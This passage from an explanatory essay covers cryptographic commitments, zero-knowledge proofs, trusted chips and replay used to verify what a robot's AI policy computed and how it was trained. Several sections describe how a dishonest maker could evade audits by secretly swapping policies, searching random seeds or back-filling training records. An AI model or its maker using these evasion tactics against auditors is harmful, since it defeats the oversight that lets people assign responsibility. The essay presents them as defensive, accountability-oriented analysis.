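The custodian never sees the footage, and the court doesn't need to see all of it. Instead of using a simple chain, the arm can build a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints of its camera frames in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left. At ten frames a second, a day's recording has 864,000 frames. The maker can prove that any one of them belongs to the recording by revealing that frame and 20 fingerprints, without disclosing footage of the other people the camera filmed that day.

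In Key Largo, a fingerprint held by someone other than Tesla would have shown the police that a crash file existed. It could also have confirmed years later that the recovered copy was intact. But it could not have replaced the file if the experts had failed to recover it.

A commitment also doesn't guarantee that the robot runs the committed policy, so the maker still has to show that this policy produces the recorded command from the recorded frame. An expert who has the weights can check this by running the policy on the frame again. If the maker won't let anyone see the weights, it needs a cryptographic proof.

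### How to prove a result without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement would be that the policy with this published fingerprint outputs "carry on" when given the frame with that fingerprint.

A neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the products. The proof software rewrites the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the maker publishes a table of correct inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Many systems handle the long sums with a method called sumcheck, which lets someone check a total without adding up the terms.

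Suppose the maker says that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The maker uses the formula *f*(*x*,*y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, which gives those four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The maker adds *f*(*x*,0) and *f*(*x*,1) and sends the result, 8 + *x*. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 4. The maker's line gives 8 + 4 = 12 there.
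3. The maker sends *f*(4,*y*), which is 14*y* − 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1 again, gets −1 and 13, and confirms that they add up to 12.
4. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 10, and the line gives 139. She now needs only one value, *f*(4,10), and the maker proves from its commitment that this is 139.

If the maker had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false line in step 1, such as 8 + 2*x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so an *x* chosen at random from billions of values would almost certainly be one where the false line and the true line differ. The maker would then have to justify another false number in the next round, and its final answer would contradict its commitment.

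This saves the checker no work with only four numbers, but each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. The software can derive the "random" values from a fingerprint of the maker's earlier messages, so the maker can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

The messages in this example still reveal some information. From 8 + *x*, the checker learns that the first two numbers add up to 8. A zero-knowledge system hides this by mixing in random numbers that the maker committed to in advance, while keeping the checks valid. A maker that wants to keep its weights secret needs this step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system without it and estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

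### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs for large models used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with seven billion weights. Specialised systems have become much faster. The table takes its figures for DeepProve from Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), for zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and for Sable from Solberg.

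| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.34 to 0.47 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s per run | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s |

The researchers used different hardware and security settings, so small differences between the rows mean little. Sable is fast partly because it leaves out zero knowledge.

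Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a proof system that hides the model's weights. Anthropic wants to help users check whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model, since "judging from the model's output alone is unreliable". According to Solberg, the system has proved results from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. It handles sequences of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second on one data-centre processor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model takes.

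All these systems prove the computations of language models, but OpenVLA is built around one, so the figures give a rough idea of what proving a robot's computations would take. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a result as to compute it. OpenVLA computes about six movements a second. At the same ratio, each movement would take seven or eight seconds to prove, and keeping up with a working robot would occupy 41 to 50 processors, which is more than any warehouse would pay for.

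Proving selected moments afterwards looks much more realistic. The visitor was in plain view for two seconds, or twelve movements. The proof would take about a minute and a half at Sable's ratio and two to three minutes at FlashProve's. It would also be affordable, since Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Someone would first have to extend these systems to OpenVLA's image networks, which could change the figures. *NanoZK* (2026) suggests saving time by proving each layer of a network separately, so that many machines can work at once, and linking the layers by fingerprints, like the entries in a log.

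The robot would still have to make its commitments while it operates, but this takes little time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committing to every intermediate value in a run of the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with the about 167 milliseconds OpenVLA has for each movement. A checker can later ask for the values and weights along a path through the network and recompute that part, which took 12 milliseconds. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof because it tests only a sample of the computation. The robot must also store the intermediate values, or its maker must be able to recompute them exactly.

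### Trusted chips and supervised replay

Makers can also show which program ran with two methods that take less computation. The first uses a trusted chip containing a secret key from its manufacturer. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and uses the key to sign a statement that this program ran. In the second, supervised replay, an independent examiner reruns the committed policy on the committed frames, perhaps on the maker's premises.

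| Method | Who sees the weights | What people have to trust | Live or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the maker | The cryptography and the proof software | Afterwards, for selected moments |
| Trusted chip | Only the maker | The chip's manufacturer and design | Live |
| Supervised replay | The maker and the examiner | The examiner | Afterwards |

Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast but dependent on the manufacturer and on how well it built the chip's protected area. Robots add a difficulty that data centres mostly avoid, because the chip sits in a machine in somebody's warehouse, and the people who could open the case may have something to hide.

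Rerunning a model's calculation takes far less time than proving its output. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports times for one block of a transformer, the type of network in most language models. Proving the block's output took 40.9 seconds and checking the proof took 0.18 seconds, while rerunning the block took 0.09 seconds. An examiner with access to the weights could therefore repeat the calculation in half the time she would need to check a proof. Courts can already give an expert confidential access to evidence, so the visitor would gain more from commitments and a replay than from a zero-knowledge proof. Proofs are more useful to people who will never get that access, such as an insurer, a customer or the public.

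Replay has a technical problem, though, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round numbers as they go, and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A neural network adds up billions of products, and different chips divide the work differently, which changes the order. Solberg notes that the order can change even with the number of requests a server handles together.

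For a robot, the difference between the two chips' results is usually harmless, perhaps a fraction of a millimetre, but it matters when a decision is close. If the arm stops whenever its score for "person" passes 0.5, the same input might score 0.4999 on the robot's own chip and 0.5001 on the examiner's. The arm would keep moving in the first case and stop in the second.

The examiner can use the same kind of chip with the same settings. She can also accept small differences, which is the approach in *DiFR*, but then a maker could hide small changes within the margin. Sable avoids the problem by using only whole numbers, so that every chip gets the same answer. This reduces accuracy somewhat. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. The maker therefore has to run the whole-number version in the robot, because a proof based on that version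 wouldn't establish what the original did.

Random noise gives a dishonest maker another way to cheat. Suppose a robot starts each movement from random noise, as the π models do, and it hit someone while running a cheaper policy that its maker had secretly installed. To hide the switch, the maker wants to show that the approved policy would have made the same movement. If that policy would do so for only 4% of noise values, a maker who tries 100 values has a 98% chance of finding one that works. Kroll and colleagues warn about this kind of rerunning. Sable addresses it by deriving the random values partly from a number that the user supplies. For a robot, the custodian could supply that number each morning.

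### Proving what the training data were

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a maker to prove which data produced a set of weights. The maker discloses the training examples to a verifier in the order they were used, along with the training code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training on the stated examples, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. She can't expect an exact match because of the rounding problem.

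Choi and colleagues add two safeguards. First, the maker commits in advance to the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that it can't search afterwards for choices that fit a false history. Second, they use the fact that a network temporarily does better on examples it was just trained on. Suppose the arm's maker claims to have trained the network on 2,000 frames of people without vests just before checkpoint 40. The network at checkpoint 40 should do noticeably better on those frames than on similar frames it was never trained on. If it doesn't, the maker may have added them to the records later.

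These checks caught many kinds of cheating, including every attack known from earlier research on proofs of training. But a verifier who repeats only part of the training can miss a small lie. If the training is divided into 100 stretches and she repeats ten at random, she has a 90% chance of missing a single false one. If ten are false, she has about a one-in-three chance of missing them all.

Later researchers have tried to prove how a system was trained without revealing the data. This is much harder than proving one decision because training repeats the calculation many times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several attempts. Kaizen, from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with ten million weights, so ten thousand such steps would take 102 days.

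Fine-tuning is easier to prove. Xia and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights when only a small add-on is trained. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the system worked equally well for robots, a hospital that adapted a robot model in 1,000 steps could prove the whole process in about one and a half to three days.

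Liang and colleagues propose a scheme that doesn't require proving the training. The maker first commits to the finished weights. An auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, and the maker then proves how well the committed model does on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate that proving the main operations would take 131 seconds, based on timing the parts separately, and that checking the result would take under half a second.

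The order prevents the maker from training on the test. If the robots run the committed weights, it also prevents the maker from presenting one product for inspection and selling another, as Volkswagen did. An auditor could send the arm's maker 500 new pictures of people in ordinary clothes and learn how often the arm would stop without seeing the weights, but she would not learn whether the training footage had contained such people. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

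### A valid proof of a bad decision

The maker of the vest-detecting arm could pass every check described here. It could publish its commitments on time, keep a perfect log and prove that the approved policy produced the output "carry on" from the frame of the visitor. That proof would be valid even though the arm hit her. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about rules in general, that proving an organisation followed its procedure doesn't make the procedure a good one.

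For some programs, engineers can go further and prove mathematically that the software always meets a written specification, as Kroll and colleagues say the aviation industry does. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a person, so engineers can't prove that the arm stops for people and can only gather evidence of it from tests.

A proof also doesn't show that its inputs were accurate. If a label covered the lens, or someone replaced the frames before the arm fingerprinted them, the maker would be proving something about a false picture. A camera could sign each frame as it records it, which would expose a later swap but not the label. Investigators have to compare the log with other evidence, as the NTSB did when it checked Uber's log against the Volvo's own recorders. They also have to ask whether the log is complete, because the chain reveals entries removed or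 changed after the fingerprint left the robot, but not events the robot never recorded.

Finally, the seals have to last as long as the records. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Anyone who keeps robot records for years should therefore be ready to fingerprint them again with a newer method while the old seals can still be trusted.
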